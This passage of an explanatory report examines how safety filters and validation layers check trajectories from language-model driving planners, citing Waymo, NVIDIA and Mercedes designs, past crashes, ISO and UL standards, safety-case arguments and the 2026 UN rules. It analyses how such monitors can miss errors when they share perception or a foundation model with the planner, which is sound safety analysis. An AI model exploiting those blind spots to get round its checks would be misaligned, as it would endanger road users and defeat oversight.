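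Chinese carmakers have given these models a more direct role. Li Auto began delivering cars with a VLA as the planner in August 2025, and XPeng announced a new VLA for its cars that November. Both companies sell the feature as driver assistance, so the driver is responsible for catching a bad decision. In Britain in 2024, Wayve tested a model that drove on public roads and commented on its driving, with a safety driver on board. Mobileye builds the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety into its driving software.

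Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, argues against relying on a single network. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), he says that even the best models "still hallucinate" and that purely end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety bar. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as rivals that use such systems and points out that stricter standards would favour Waymo's head start.

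### What checks the trajectory

Waymo's onboard validation layer compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls the layer a "hard backstop" against plans that break a limit or risk a collision. The company does not say whether, when a plan fails, the car receives a corrected trajectory, a different one or an order to stop.

The layer differs from a formal filter because it is based on AI, including reinforcement learning, so a proof about a short formula does not cover it. It is also uncertain how independent the layer is. Waymo calls it independent, but the company's earlier description lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the decoder that generates the trajectory. The layer may have other inputs, but if the decoder misses a pedestrian, the signals it sends to the layer may omit that pedestrian too.

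During development, Waymo uses an AI critic to find poor driving, and warns that without one the driving model would be evaluating its own driving. But the driving model, the critic and the simulator all derive from the same foundation model, so all three could share a blind spot.

Driving on real roads is the best test of whether that matters. Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is strong evidence about the whole vehicle, but it does not show how much the validation layer contributed. The evidence is weaker for deaths because fatal crashes are rare. American drivers have a little over one per 100 million miles, so they would have only two or three in 200 million miles.

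NVIDIA's design is closer to a filter that rejects plans. A diagram by NVIDIA (2025) shows a learned end-to-end model alongside a conventional system with separate perception, prediction and planning. The car's controls receive either the learned model's plan, once it has passed the safety guardrails, or a fallback plan. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes this pairing in the Mercedes-Benz CLA and says it provides redundancy in sensing as well as planning. If the conventional system does have its own perception, it could detect an obstacle that the learned model missed.

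Huang said that the car returns to the simpler system when it is not very confident. That alone would be a poor trigger for hallucinations, because a driving model can be confident and wrong. But NVIDIA later described the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions with defined bounds. Such functions can reject a plan however confident the model is.

The guardrails include automatic emergency braking, which is useful but acts late. In the car-following case, braking at 6 m/s² from 1.5 seconds before the predicted collision would prevent a crash if the car ahead kept its speed. If that car also braked at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle would need 67 m to stop from 28.4 m/s but would have only about 46 m (the 12.4 m gap plus the 33.3 m that the other car needs to stop).

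The CLA earned the best overall score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-test programme, which covers emergency braking and lane keeping as well as crash protection. NVIDIA holds certificates for its operating system and development processes. Neither the score nor the certificates measure how often the guardrails stop a dangerous plan from the learned model.

The Mercedes system also relies on its driver. La Rocco reports in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that it is a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise at all times. It is on sale in China and North America, and selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich were due to get it at the end of 2026. On a test drive through central Berlin, it coped with manoeuvring lorries, cargo bikes and roadworks without anyone having to intervene. But it took one right turn so briskly that a cyclist had to swerve around the car. Neither the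 planner nor the safety system prevented this, though one turn is little evidence of how often it happens.

### When the safety layer failed as well

The best-documented failures of safety layers come from vehicles without a language model. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The factory braking might have helped. Uber's software also waited one second after detecting an emergency before responding, because the developers were worried about false alarms.

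In San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi's fail-safe manoeuvre made a crash worse. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, struck the pedestrian and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it started to pull the car over. Pulling over is a reasonable response to many collisions, but here it dragged the pedestrian about 6 m. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles.

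A learned planner and its safety layer may both have failed in the case behind Waymo's school bus recall. In December 2025, the company recalled the software in about 3,000 robotaxis because they could drive past stopped school buses that had their warning lights on. Waymo says its validation layer checks compliance with traffic law. If the layer was running on those cars and covered this law, it failed to block the planner's illegal manoeuvre. This is an inference from Waymo's description, not a finding of the recall, and there is no basis for blaming hallucination.

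### What the standards cover

Five documents matter most for a language model with a filter. None of them requires a particular kind of filter.

| Document | What it covers | What it would address in the car-following case |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A memory error that turns a command to brake into one to accelerate |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault, because the design is not good enough or people misuse it in foreseeable ways | A planner that works as built and still reports that the car ahead is pulling away |
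| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles, including its data, training, testing and monitoring | Training data with too few examples of cars holding a steady speed |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle | The argument that a false report will not lead to a crash |
| IEEE 2846 | Assumptions about other road users | How hard the car ahead might brake |

ISO 26262 gives each hazard an integrity level from A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. Level D requires the most rigorous development. IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions that a safety model must consider but doesn't set their values, so two filters could follow it and still require different gaps between vehicles.

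Hallucination fits ISO 21448 best, because nothing in the system has broken. The standard classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers must reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. This search is especially hard with a language model, which may fail on a combination of objects and wording that nobody thought to test. A filter reduces the burden by checking the command in every scenario, but developers must then search for scenarios in which the filter fails.

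Mahawatta Dona and colleagues criticize ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for giving little concrete guidance on how to test vision-language models. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, provides some of that guidance. NVIDIA proposes using Alpamayo's written reasoning as evidence for ISO/PAS 8800, since the text might reveal whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. The experiments on Alpamayo 1.5 weaken this proposal, because the path often did not follow the direction stated in the text.

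### How a safety case argues for a filter

According to Connected Automated Driving, a European information site, a safety case consists of claims, arguments for them and supporting evidence. For a language-model planner, the hardest claim to support would be that the model itself meets level D, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, so engineers cannot trace each safety requirement to a piece of code and test it.

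ISO 26262 offers a way around this called decomposition. Developers may divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent components. In the most lopsided version, one component meets level D and the other needs only ordinary quality management. If the filter takes on the whole burden, the planner can be a language model. For the car-following case, the top claim is that no command from the planner will make the ego vehicle hit the car ahead. The argument needs four supporting claims:

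1. Every command passes through the filter, and the filter blocks any command after which the fail-safe manoeuvre would not work. The evidence is a proof, plus an inspection showing that the planner has no other route to the pedals.
2. The filter's software and hardware meet level D. The evidence includes code reviews and tests in which engineers introduce faults on purpose.
3. The planner cannot disturb the filter, for example by overwriting its memory or using up its computing time. NVIDIA's Halos system addresses this with a software layer that isolates safety-critical functions.
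4. The filter's information about the gap and both speeds is accurate enough. The evidence is a comparison of its sensor readings with the true values over many drives.

Carmakers have long experience with the second and third claims. The fourth claim is the most vulnerable, because the argument fails if the filter gets its information from the planner's perception.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the planner issues a dangerous command once every 10 hours and the filter misses one dangerous command in a million. If the two fail independently, one dangerous command gets through every 10 million hours. Now suppose that 1% of the dangerous commands result from a perception error that also misleads the filter. The filter misses all of those, so one gets through every 1,000 hours. A separate detector could reduce that rate, while a more reliable formula or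 computer would barely change it.

A filter could meet level D of ISO 26262 and still approve a path through a pedestrian who is missing from its list of obstacles. If the filter processes the incomplete list correctly, it has no fault in that standard's sense. ISO 21448 covers the missing pedestrian, so the safety case has to satisfy both standards.

Needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash, so the safety case also needs an argument that the filter will rarely brake hard without cause. That argument cannot rely on the planner, because the filter is designed to override it.

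NVIDIA's design, with its rule-based guardrails and certified operating system, suits this form of argument fairly well. Engineers cannot verify Waymo's AI-based validation layer as they would a short formula, so Waymo's case has to rest more heavily on simulation and on its record of driverless miles.

### The UN rules and US law

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. They require an audited safety management system, credible tests, a data recorder and monitoring once vehicles are on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. The rules centre on a safety case, in which the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing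 fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The rules thus leave the design to the manufacturer. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single performance threshold. A company could use a proved filter, an AI-based one or none, if its evidence convinces the assessor. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an amendment proposed in June that would require manufacturers to describe how the system responds to failures, including any fallback, redundancy or diversity of systems, but would not require a second system.

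The forum adopted UN Regulation No. 185 for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It also adopted a Global Technical Regulation that suits both those countries and others, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits Regulation No. 185, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and such regulations normally take effect six months after notification. The regulation was therefore not yet in force in early December 2026, and it will not bind countries that formally object. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory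 national standards with more detailed requirements.

The new rules require a full safety case for automated driving, but they apply only to systems that perform the whole driving task. Cars whose drivers must supervise constantly, including those with the Mercedes system and the VLAs from Li Auto and XPeng, fall under separate rules for driver assistance. The new rules therefore do not cover the cars in which a language model has the most direct control.

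The Global Technical Regulation has no legal force in the United States unless federal regulators write it into their own rules. The country supported the regulation and must now consider it. Existing federal vehicle standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, not a planner's decisions. Regulators act mainly after a vehicle is on the road, through investigations and recalls. Since 2021, a federal order has also required companies to report certain crashes.

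Work on a second phase of the UN rules has begun. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect an entire fleet. Such a plan would be useful for learned planners, because every car in a fleet may run the same model, so a scene that causes an error in one car could cause the same error in the others.
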